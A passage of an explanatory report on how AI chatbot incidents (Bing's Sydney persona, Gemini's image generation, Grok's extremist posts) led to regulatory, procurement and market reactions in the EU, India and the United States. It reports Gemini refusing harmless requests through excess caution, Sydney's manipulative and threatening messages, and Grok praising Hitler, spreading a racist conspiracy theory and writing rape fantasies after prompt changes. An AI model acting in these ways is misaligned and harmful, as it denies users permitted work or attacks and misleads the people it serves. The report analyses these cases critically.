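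One piece of evidence that Sydney played some part is a mistake in a Politico article. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* includes a declaration of love to a New York Times journalist among the feats with which ChatGPT had dazzled the internet, but the declaration came from Bing. The mistake is understandable, since both chatbots came from the same family of OpenAI models. If lawmakers made it too, they partly blamed ChatGPT for something Microsoft's product had done. A single sentence in a news article is thin support for that, though. At most, Sydney added to the alarm that ChatGPT had already caused.

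### How the persona itself spread

Sydney may have had a more lasting effect on other companies' systems through training data, without anyone deciding that it should. Users posted their conversations online, journalists quoted them at length, and later models learned from those transcripts because developers train models on web text. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who thinks people mostly laughed the episode off, argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that this makes the persona available to every such model. Gwern also points out that the new Bing didn't even need retraining, because it could search the web and add articles about Sydney to its input.

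Gwern's most striking example came about a year and a half after the launch, from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, which had no part in building Bing. Users reported bringing out a Sydney-like character in its base version, the form a model has before fine-tuning. One would expect to see the character there, because a base model that has learned from the transcripts can continue text that looks like a chat with an AI called Sydney. Fine-tuning usually hides the other characters a model could imitate, but may not remove them. Gwern also mentions manipulative or threatening messages from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot, but says only that these were "possibly" descended from the Sydney chats.

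These anecdotes can support two different claims. The first is that models have learned about Sydney as a famous character and can play it when a user asks for it by name, just as they could play Sherlock Holmes. The second, more serious claim is that training on the transcripts made models more hostile even when nobody had mentioned Sydney. But something other than the transcripts might have caused that hostility. Roose wondered whether Sydney itself had drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, and later models will have been trained on the same stories. To separate the two influences, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the transcripts and compare how they behave.

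If Gwern is right, though, an incident at one company can cause a similar fault in other companies' models. The publicity that got Microsoft to act within a day would also have supplied much of the text from which its competitors' models learned the persona. Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations, but it couldn't recall the transcripts, so each developer that wanted to keep Sydney out of a new model would have to filter its own training data.

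## Gemini's images of people, 2024

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini, its chatbot originally called Bard, the ability to make pictures, including of people. Later that month, users shared historically absurd pictures it had made, such as America's Founding Fathers as Black men, the pope as a woman and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. According to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies*, some users who asked for straight couples got gay ones. Gemini also often refused to draw white people, even when users asked for them directly.

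Most of the anger came from the political right. The New York Post and others called Google "woke", and Elon Musk called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational". Musk had a commercial interest in the matter, since his company xAI sold a competing chatbot. Tay and Sydney had alarmed people but gave neither political party much to campaign on. Gemini's pictures fitted an argument Americans were already having about race and diversity, which affected who reacted and for how long.

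### Google's explanation

On Wednesday, February 21, Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark". The next day it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, and on Friday a senior vice president gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where variety is plainly wrong, such as historical scenes. Second, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests that it misread as sensitive.

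Raghavan didn't say which part of the system held the tuning. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) describes the usual candidates. Developers can reward a model during training for behaving as they wish, write a system prompt that asks for a range of ethnicities, or have software rewrite a user's request before it reaches the image model. If the software adds "of various ethnicities" to every request that involves people, it works well for "a judge" or "someone walking a dog", but for "a German soldier in 1943" it produces roughly what Gemini's users saw.

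Google kept Gemini's image generation of people turned off for six months. It could have removed a single added phrase quickly, so either the phrase wasn't the only problem or Google wanted much more testing before risking a relaunch.

Raghavan explained the refusals less fully. Critics complained that Gemini refused to make pictures of white people in particular. He wrote that Google had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any group, but he did not explain why excess caution would have affected one group more than others.

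He also tried to keep the blame from spreading to other parts of Google. He described the Gemini app as separate from Google Search, the company's underlying AI models and its other products, and recommended Search for reliable information about current events.

### The pause, the share price and the return

On Tuesday, February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to the staff about Gemini's pictures and its text answers, some of which had caused a separate controversy. Gemini had replied, for example, that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, an NPR story, quotes him calling the responses "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* reports that Google confirmed the memo. The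 measures Pichai promised applied only to Google: structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Investors reacted too. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* calculated that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen 5.4% since the pause, a loss of $96.9 billion, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had moved by only 0.3%. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* counted only the fall during Monday, February 26, which reached 4.4%. The small change in the index makes a general slump an unlikely cause, and investors seem to have treated this as Google's problem. The comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to the pictures, because investors had other reasons to doubt Google's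 position in AI, and many may have read the episode as one more sign that it was falling behind.

In his memo, Pichai pledged a relaunch within weeks. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reports that Google announced the feature's return on August 28, six months after the pause. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company offered pictures of people first to paying subscribers, in English, using a new image model called Imagen 3. It excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google moved more slowly and carefully than Microsoft, which had loosened its limits on Bing within days.

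### The same fault at Adobe and Meta

Other companies' image generators had the same problem. In March 2024 Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, gave similar requests to Adobe's image generator, Firefly. It drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. When he asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, it drew one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that people also criticized Meta's image generator, Imagine, for showing racially diverse Founding Fathers.

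These faults are correlated, and the reason is unusually easy to explain. Adobe had trained Firefly on stock photographs, openly licensed pictures and public-domain material, so its training data differed a good deal from Google's, but both companies had corrected for stereotypes. Image generators trained on existing pictures tend to reproduce the stereotypes in them, such as portraits of chief executives who are all white men, and earlier tools had embarrassed their makers by doing so. Brookings describes how criticism of these stereotypes led developers to adopt techniques for making the results more diverse. Developers across the industry had therefore already reacted to one another's failures, or at least to the same complaints, and their reaction introduced the next shared fault.

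Companies that write their own system prompts can therefore still make the same mistakes if they are responding to the same critics, as they often are.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes as a dissenting voice, attributed Gemini's errors to an extreme left-wing outlook that entered the product through Google's culture. Albergotti considers them a technical shortcoming, because current models struggle to distinguish when their designers want variety from when they want historical accuracy. He points out that Adobe, a more traditional company, has never been known for employee activism, which makes it hard to blame Google's culture alone. But the technical limit explains only why the attempt to add variety misfired. Designers at both companies still decided to make that attempt, and the comparison with Adobe will not satisfy someone who objects to that decision.

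Adobe got much less blame. Albergotti noted that it was less prominent than Google and had not become a political target. Customers had been complaining about the same thing in Firefly since May 2023, nine months before the Gemini row, and one had written that whoever was "throttling" it belonged to "the woke religion". Like Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney, these posts attracted little attention until a more famous case made them newsworthy. Albergotti tested Firefly after a colleague noticed that its results resembled Gemini's, so Google's trouble brought Adobe some scrutiny, though hardly any punishment.

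Adobe replied that it had not designed Firefly for photorealistic pictures of real or historical events, and it conceded that the images were "inadvertently off base". It said it fixes such problems through methods such as retraining and adjusting filters, but it announced no pause. No documented evidence shows that Adobe, Meta or any other rival changed its image generator because of what happened to Google, though they could easily have done so without telling anyone.

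### India's advisory of March 1

The fastest official reaction came from India, after a user of X, formerly Twitter, asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Scroll's *Only 'large platforms' need Centre's permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024) quotes the reply. Gemini wrote that people had accused Modi of policies some experts would call fascist, and listed his party's Hindu nationalist ideology and its crackdown on dissent among the grounds. When asked the same question about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Gemini had called it "complex and highly contested". A journalist at the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" and urged the government to take note.

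On February 23, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, wrote in a post reproduced by Business Today (2024) that the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the country's IT rules and several provisions of criminal law. Rule 3(1)(b) requires "intermediaries", meaning services that carry other people's posts, to act against eleven categories of unlawful content. It was not obvious that the rule covered a chatbot's own answer, and in *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*, Hindustan Times could not establish which of the eleven categories he meant.

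The government sent Google a notice asking for an explanation. Business Today's *'Sorry, we are unreliable'* (2024), citing the Times of India, reports that the minister said Google had apologized and told him the platform was unreliable. According to Rediff Money's *Digital Nagriks Not To Be Experimented On, Warns MoS IT To Google* (2024), he responded on February 24 that unreliability did not exempt anyone from the law, and that India's "digital nagriks" (digital citizens) were not to be experimented on.

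On March 1, a week after the minister's first post, his ministry sent an advisory to all intermediaries and platforms. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) told them to do the following, with immediate effect:

- obtain the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, and label its output as possibly unreliable;
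- make sure their systems permitted no bias or discrimination and no threat to the integrity of elections;
- label synthetic media that could serve as misinformation or deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or pictures), so that others could trace who had created it;
- report within 15 days on what they had done.

The advisory doesn't mention Gemini, Google or Modi, and the only predecessor it names is an advisory on deepfakes from December 26, 2023. By the strict standard, its text contains no documented link to the incident, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The minister who had complained was responsible for the subject, and the ministry acted within a week. The advisory also uses the word "unreliable", an odd choice for a regulator because no law had defined it, and Google had reportedly just used the same word to excuse itself. Indian newspapers made the connection too,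 and Udayavani introduced the advisory as following the controversy over Modi.

Gemini's answer about Modi did much more to prompt the advisory than the pictures did. Chandrasekhar complained about the answer, and Business Today reported the pictures as a separate embarrassment. The pictures may have contributed a little. Four days before the advisory, the senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, warned that Gemini's models needed proper training and that "racial biases and many other biases will not be tolerated". He may have been thinking of the pictures when he mentioned race, and the advisory forbids bias in general terms.

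### The revision of March 15

Startup founders immediately objected that only giant companies could afford the testing and approvals. On March 4 Chandrasekhar posted that only large platforms needed permission, and he described the requirement as an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers could otherwise sue.

The clarification raised new problems. Sinha (2024) pointed out in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that advisories have no force of law in India and merely explain existing duties. This one cited no provision that let the government demand prior approval or that protected applicants from prosecution. And if permission really was a form of insurance, it was strange to deny it to startups. Chandrasekhar seems to have known that his legal power was limited. In a news report that AchiverAI reposted, he described the advisory as "signalling that this is the future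 of regulation".

Two weeks later, on March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one that dropped the requirements to seek permission and file status reports but kept the labels for deepfakes. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies could now release untested or unreliable models as long as they labelled the output as fallible. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists the eight services that received the new advisory: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google (for Gemini as well as YouTube), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft (for OpenAI as well as LinkedIn) and ShareChat, an Indian social network. OpenAI, which had played no part in the affair, thus received the advisory through Microsoft, its largest investor. The new advisory was still in force that November, according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024).

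India's reaction was broad almost from the start. In a week the government went from objecting to one company's chatbot to instructing all chatbot companies. Because an advisory needs no vote in parliament, the government could issue it quickly and drop its most demanding part just as quickly.

Google's own remedy was narrow. When the Hindustan Times asked Gemini the question about Modi again, the chatbot replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. The paper also tried Krutrim, a chatbot from the Indian company Ola, which declined to discuss whether Modi was a fascist but answered in detail about Indira Gandhi, Xi Jinping and Hitler. Ola may have made Krutrim avoid the question because of Google's trouble, or may have decided to do so beforehand. Any company with customers in India had reason to do the same.

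### The American order on "woke AI"

The pictures became the grounds for a federal rule in the United States 17 months later. On July 23, 2025, Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency that January, signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes him as saying at a summit that day that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

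Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with three examples of AI misbehavior. In the first, he writes that a major AI model changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the pope when users asked for pictures, because its training had put diversity ahead of accuracy. He doesn't name Google, but the description fits Gemini's pictures exactly. The second example is "another" model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. This also closely resembles a complaint about Gemini, so he may have counted one product twice. In the third, a model answered that a user should not "misgender" anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

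The order requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers toward dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and its developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing, for example, the model's system prompt. A company that openly instructed its model to diversify every crowd might therefore satisfy that principle, but it would still have to justify an image of a Black Founding Father under the truth-seeking principle.

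Trump's order does not regulate the consumer market, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to private customers. It binds only developers that want federal business. But it treats Google, whose product had misbehaved, the same as companies whose products had not, so it counts as a broad reaction under the definition used in this comparison.

### How agencies put the order into contracts

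The order gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days, until November 20, to write guidance. OMB held listening sessions with industry, as GovExec (2025) reported, and issued the guidance on December 11. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) told agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model, add them to existing contracts where practicable, and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

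Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask about system prompts, safety filters and the results of bias tests, such as asking a model the same political question about each of two parties. It can ask whether the developer altered the model to comply with another government's regulations, which could include India's. If a model violates the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract, and Trump's order then makes the vendor pay to remove the system.

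The order's leading example is a set of pictures, but its requirements cover language models. For tools that generate images or voices, OMB asks agencies to use the guidance in their documentation requirements only "where practicable". The binding terms would at least partly cover a chatbot such as Gemini, which sends image requests to a separate image model, but might not cover a stand-alone image generator like Firefly, which had the same fault.

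The Department of Energy, for example, turned the guidance into contract terms. On May 8, 2026, more than two years after the pictures, it sent its contracting officers a letter with a clause to insert in contracts. According to the department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the clause covers how a contractor designs, configures, operates and maintains its AI systems, and the contractor must pass it on to subcontractors at every level. As a result, small firms unaware of the Gemini controversy could be bound by a clause that stems from it.

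The letter has large exemptions. It applies only where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying, so ordinary office software with some AI in it may be exempt. It excludes national security systems. For now, it also excludes contracts for managing and operating the department's sites, such as its national laboratories, because the department had not worked out how to apply the principles to research. Enforcement may also be weak, and vendors might change their documents more than their models. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

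### Did the incident cause the rules?

Gemini's behavior may have led to these rules, or politicians may have already wanted them and used Gemini as an argument. Both could be true, and the evidence favors a different explanation in each of the two countries.

Part of India's policy was clearly older than the Gemini incident. The ministry had been sending platforms letters and advisories about deepfakes since November 2023. On February 14, nine days before he complained about Gemini, Chandrasekhar told the Hindustan Times that the government was discussing rules on algorithmic bias, though he did not expect to change the rules on deepfakes before the general election that spring. But requiring permission for AI models was new, and it went against the government's statement to parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering regulating the growth of AI. The obvious explanation is that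 Gemini's answer prompted the reversal and the approaching election made the government hurry.

However, an official told Mohanty and Sahu that the ministry issued the advisory under another agency's influence, not on its own initiative. If so, someone elsewhere in the government may have long wanted tighter control and seen an opportunity. The quick retreat makes a carefully prepared plan less likely, and the official may have been distancing the ministry from a policy that had gone badly.

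The ministry dropped its demand for permission, the requirement that the Gemini incident explains best, within two weeks. The revision kept the labels for deepfakes, which the ministry had been pursuing for months. Companies also still had to label unreliable models, so the incident had some lasting effect.

The incident has a documented link to the American order but not to the Indian advisory, yet it probably did less to bring about the order. A government alarmed by the pictures would not normally wait 17 months. Google had apologized within days, and pictures of people had been back for almost a year when Trump signed the order. The government had changed in the meantime. According to GovExec, the administration spent 2025 trying to remove "woke" AI from federal operations. The order's definition of DEI extends to critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias, which have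 little to do with how Gemini drew Vikings.

Gemini may still have influenced what the order requires. The order lists "historical accuracy" first among a truthful model's priorities, ahead of scientific inquiry. That ranking is odd for a rule about chatbots unless its drafters had Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers in mind. The images also gave them an example that needed no explanation and that Google itself had called wrong. Without it, the administration would probably have issued a similar order with a less persuasive opening. This fits the view that politicians who already have a plan determine what follows a shock.

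The order is also poor evidence that people blamed other developers for what Google had done. Adobe's and Meta's tools had the same fault, and a regulator could have cited them to justify a rule for all developers, but Trump cited neither. He was targeting an ideology that he believed had spread through the industry, and he needed only one notorious example for that.

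## Grok's extremist posts, 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" fifteen days before Trump signed his order against "woke AI". None of the order's three examples of misbehaving models came from Grok. Grok's posts were more recent and much uglier than Gemini's pictures, but they seem to have led to no rule for other developers, and they probably did little harm even to xAI.

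Grok is available in an app and through an account on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. When a user mentions that account in a post, Grok publishes its answer as a reply that anyone reading the thread can see. Grok's misbehavior was therefore public, like Tay's, whereas Bing's users had to share their conversations with Sydney before anyone else could read them.

### "White genocide" in May

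On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts that had nothing to do with the country. The phrase comes from a racist conspiracy theory, and Futurism noted that Musk, a white South African, promotes the theory.

xAI explained that somebody had changed the reply bot's system prompt early that morning without authorization. In the company's statement, which IT-Online reproduced, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't name the person responsible. It had used the same explanation in February, when, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, Grok had briefly censored certain sources. Around the time of the South Africa posts, Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether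 the same change was to blame.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also said it would stop employees from editing the prompt without a review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called this the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public. That claim is doubtful, because Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024.

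These measures are designed to prevent security breaches in which one person gets around the rules. They offer much less protection against a bad change that the company makes on purpose. The next failure, eight weeks later, followed one of xAI's own updates.

### "MechaHitler" in July

On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. On July 8, after another update, Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). Grok also wrote graphic rape fantasies about individual users. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, and JNS reported that xAI suspended Grok's ability to post.

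Musk at first said Grok had been too compliant and too easy for users to manipulate, which is roughly what Microsoft had first said about Tay. A few days later xAI explained more fully and apologized for the "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* called the apology rare, and KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes it at length. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model writes a reply. It said that for 16 hours, old code it had meant to retire made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said it had removed the code and rebuilt the system around it, and it promised to publish the new system prompt.

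AFP adds that the update was supposed to make Grok behave more like a human. The instructions that xAI blamed included lines telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people. In a thread full of neo-Nazi remarks, an instruction to match the tone encourages Grok to add another. Bing's chatbot had also picked up its users' tone, but Microsoft regarded that as a defect, whereas xAI had asked for it.

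FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports a slightly different cause. xAI had apparently added an instruction to the system prompt not to "shy away" from certain claims, and later removed it. Both instructions may have contributed. Either way, the fault lay in xAI's own text or code, which no other company would have had in its product.

xAI stressed that the faulty code was independent of the underlying language model. The company had an interest in this claim, since it presented a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. The claim may well be right as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that the model was sound. Developers fine-tune models partly so that they will refuse to praise Hitler even when a prompt nudges them toward it, and on July 8 whatever training of this kind Grok had received was not enough. Whether rival models would have resisted the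 same nudge is a separate question. Researchers could answer it by giving several companies' models the same instructions and the same threads. If the others also gave way, the weakness would be a correlated fault after all, and only the prompt that exposed it would be xAI's own.

Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her departure the same week, but she didn't mention Grok in the announcement and had reportedly been planning for months to leave.

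### The court order in Turkey

The fastest official reaction came from Turkey, where a criminal court in Ankara ordered a block on Grok's content on July 9. The court acted because the chatbot had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values, not because of its posts about Hitler. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* shows that Turkey had not banned the chatbot, although some news reports said it had. Yaman Akdeniz, a specialist in internet law at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the court blocked about 50 posts that the authorities had identified. Grok was still accessible in Turkey when Global Voices published its article. The authorities also opened an investigation.

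Turkey had apparently never blocked an AI chatbot's output before, but it routinely blocked other online content. Global Voices cites a 2023 count by the monitoring group Free Web Turkey of more than 219,000 blocked web addresses, including 5,641 social media posts. The court treated Grok's replies much as Turkish courts treat an insulting post by a person. The block required no new law about AI and did not affect other chatbots. It had little effect on Grok either, since blocking 50 existing posts does not prevent new ones.

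Poland's government complained the same day. Grok had insulted Polish politicians too, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. India had earlier objected to Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi. The Polish complaint also concerned antisemitism, so we can't conclude that governments care only about insults to their own leaders. But in all three countries a chatbot had offended someone with the power to respond, which may explain the speed of the reactions better than the seriousness of the content does.

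### Poland's complaint and the Digital Services Act

Poland had a more powerful legal tool than Turkey did, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which is the EU's law on online platforms. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister for digital affairs, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. He asked her to open a DSA investigation, according to Stieffatre in *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Gawkowski argued that the harm was "by design", because xAI had told Grok not to hesitate to make politically incorrect statements. The European Commission replied that it took the matter very seriously but did not say what it would do.

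The DSA applies to services that carry other people's content, and it is strictest with "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them. Such a platform must look for "systemic risks" that arise from its service, such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Articles 34 and 35 set out these duties (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), the duties extend to Grok because X had been building it into its platform since 2024, so the risks that Grok creates are among the risks of X.

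The same model in a separate app would be much harder to regulate, because a chatbot that answers one user in private doesn't obviously carry anybody else's posts, and the DSA has no category for chatbots as such. The EU's AI Act does cover the makers of general-purpose models, but their duties under it did not begin to apply until August 2, 2025, more than three weeks after the posts. Gawkowski therefore used a law that could apply to Grok only because it was posting on X. Even if he had succeeded completely, the outcome would not have bound OpenAI or Anthropic, only X.

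X doesn't seem to have accepted that its duties covered Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the three annual risk reports X had produced and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way.

### What the Commission did next

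The Commission was slow to follow up on the extremist posts. On September 19, 2025, it sent X a request for information about Grok, and according to IT-Online some of the questions dealt with the antisemitic content of mid-2025. This documents a link between the incident and an official act, though a request for information is about the mildest act available. X replied, and VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reports that the Commission was still evaluating the answer when it ordered the company to preserve its internal documents on Grok.

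On December 5 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. The fine was for deceptive design (the blue check marks that users could buy), poor transparency about advertising, and failure to give researchers access to data. The case had begun in December 2023, long before Grok praised Hitler, and the fine was not a result of the Polish complaint.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on January 26, 2026, after users had used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. According to its notice, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and whether it should have submitted a special risk report beforehand. The risks named include illegal content, such as manipulated sexual images,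 gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Grok's extremist posts did not prompt the investigation, and the notice doesn't mention antisemitism or Hitler. The posts could still count as illegal content, because Holocaust denial is illegal in several EU countries.

On December 3, 2026, nearly 17 months after Gawkowski's letter, Vergnolle still wrote about the investigation as undecided. Part of the delay may be political. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have the €120 million fine annulled, and Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the law less. Complex cases are slow anyway, and the one that led to the fine took two years.

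The investigation could still affect other companies. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define which systems count as "related" to a platform, so that platforms can't leave their built-in chatbots out of their risk reports. Such a decision would matter to Meta, which has put its own chatbot into Facebook and Instagram. It would not apply to developers that don't run a large platform, and it would be due more to the sexualised images than to the extremist posts.

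### The federal deal that xAI lost and got back

xAI was also trying to sell Grok to the US government that summer, and there it could lose something more tangible. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other federal agencies, was signing agreements with AI companies to supply their models almost free. xAI had met GSA officials in June, and FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* found a service agreement marked as approved by GSA on June 26.

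The plan collapsed just before GSA was due to announce the partnership, when its staff were told to remove Grok, according to Futurism, which cites reporting by Wired. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* also presents the antisemitic posts as the reason the administration backed out. The evidence is a little weaker than that headline suggests, because GSA gave no official reason and Wired's sources for the explanation were two employees who believed the posts were to blame. Musk and Trump had also fallen out publicly that June, which would have been reason enough for an agency to hesitate. In August GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence from its lists was not a final decision and that it was treating all companies equally.

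Grok was also missing from USAi, a platform that GSA opened to federal agencies in August. But according to another Wired report, summarized in Landymore's *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk's "MechaHitler" AI*, the White House told GSA's leaders to make Grok available "ASAP". On September 25 the agency announced an agreement under which any federal agency could buy Grok 4 for 42 cents. The offer ran for 18 months, which GSA (2025) described as its longest for an AI product so far.

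In the meantime, GSA's AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systemic bias, tried to reproduce the reported behavior and looked for its root cause, an official told FedScoop. The agency's data office then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. GSA's review is the clearest case of a customer reacting to the posts themselves. The official didn't say whether the team had reproduced the behavior, so it is hard to judge how much the tests showed. If xAI's explanation was correct, the team would have had trouble reproducing it without the faulty code and the threads on X.

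GSA used the same kind of review for every company's models. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the review as a way to measure whole families of models against a standard, and he didn't present it as a response to Grok.

The setback put xAI about six weeks behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made their own deals with GSA in August. The lost revenue was trivial at 42 cents per agency. The more serious loss would have been the chance to get civil servants used to Grok before they settled on a competitor, which nobody has quantified.

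More than 30 advocacy organizations tried to use the order on "woke AI" against xAI. The order applied to all vendors and used Gemini's pictures as its leading example. The organizations wrote to OMB, the White House budget office responsible for carrying it out, and argued that buying Grok would conflict with the administration's own effort to prevent ideological bias in AI. Their case was reasonable, since the order required historical accuracy and Grok had disputed the number of Holocaust victims. GSA went ahead with the purchase anyway, even though Grok had also praised Hitler.

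### The Pentagon and Congress

The posts don't seem to have caused even a delay at the Department of Defense. On July 14, six days after the posts, CDAO (2025), the department's office for digital technology and AI, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Fortune (2025) noted how soon this came after "MechaHitler". The timing shows that officials saw no need to wait, but not that they weighed the posts and dismissed them, since the department had presumably chosen the companies before July 8.

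Ten House Democrats wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, on July 18 to ask whether Musk could alter the government's version of Grok on his own, and whether the department had commissioned an independent audit since July 8. On September 10, Senator Elizabeth Warren also asked whether Musk had benefited improperly from his time as a government employee, and quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025).

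The letters cite the posts as a reason for writing, but they concern only one company. In 2023, Senator Bennet had used faults in three companies' chatbots as grounds for questioning two other companies. The letters to Hegseth about Grok instead distinguish xAI from its competitors, and Warren called Grok unique because Musk had asked X's users to help train it. Like Bennet, the writers could make requests but could not enforce them.

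They didn't stop the department either. Another letter, dated February 9, 2026 (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026), objected to a plan to put Grok on the Pentagon's network and again brought up its antisemitic posts, along with the newer scandal over sexual images. That month the department signed an agreement giving Grok access to classified systems. Warren protested again in March. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok that other models did not have, and that the department's head of responsible AI had resigned after his warnings about Grok got little attention.

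On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, explains why Anthropic's Claude was missing. Anthropic was the one company, of the four that won contracts in July 2025, that wanted stricter limits. It insisted on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use of its models in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products off national security systems, an action that a federal judge found illegal in August.

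In September the Trump administration opened America.gov, a government website with an AI assistant. International Business Times' *The Trump Administration Launched An AI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that it runs on Gemini and Grok. Each chatbot had caused a scandal, but neither scandal had lasting consequences for sales to the administration.

Misbehavior may still hurt a developer. Musk had unusual political connections, and a smaller company without them might not have recovered so quickly from GSA's reversal. Private customers may also have avoided xAI without saying why. But xAI's case is poor evidence that the market or the government will punish a careless developer, and even weaker evidence that they will punish its competitors.

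### How rivals responded

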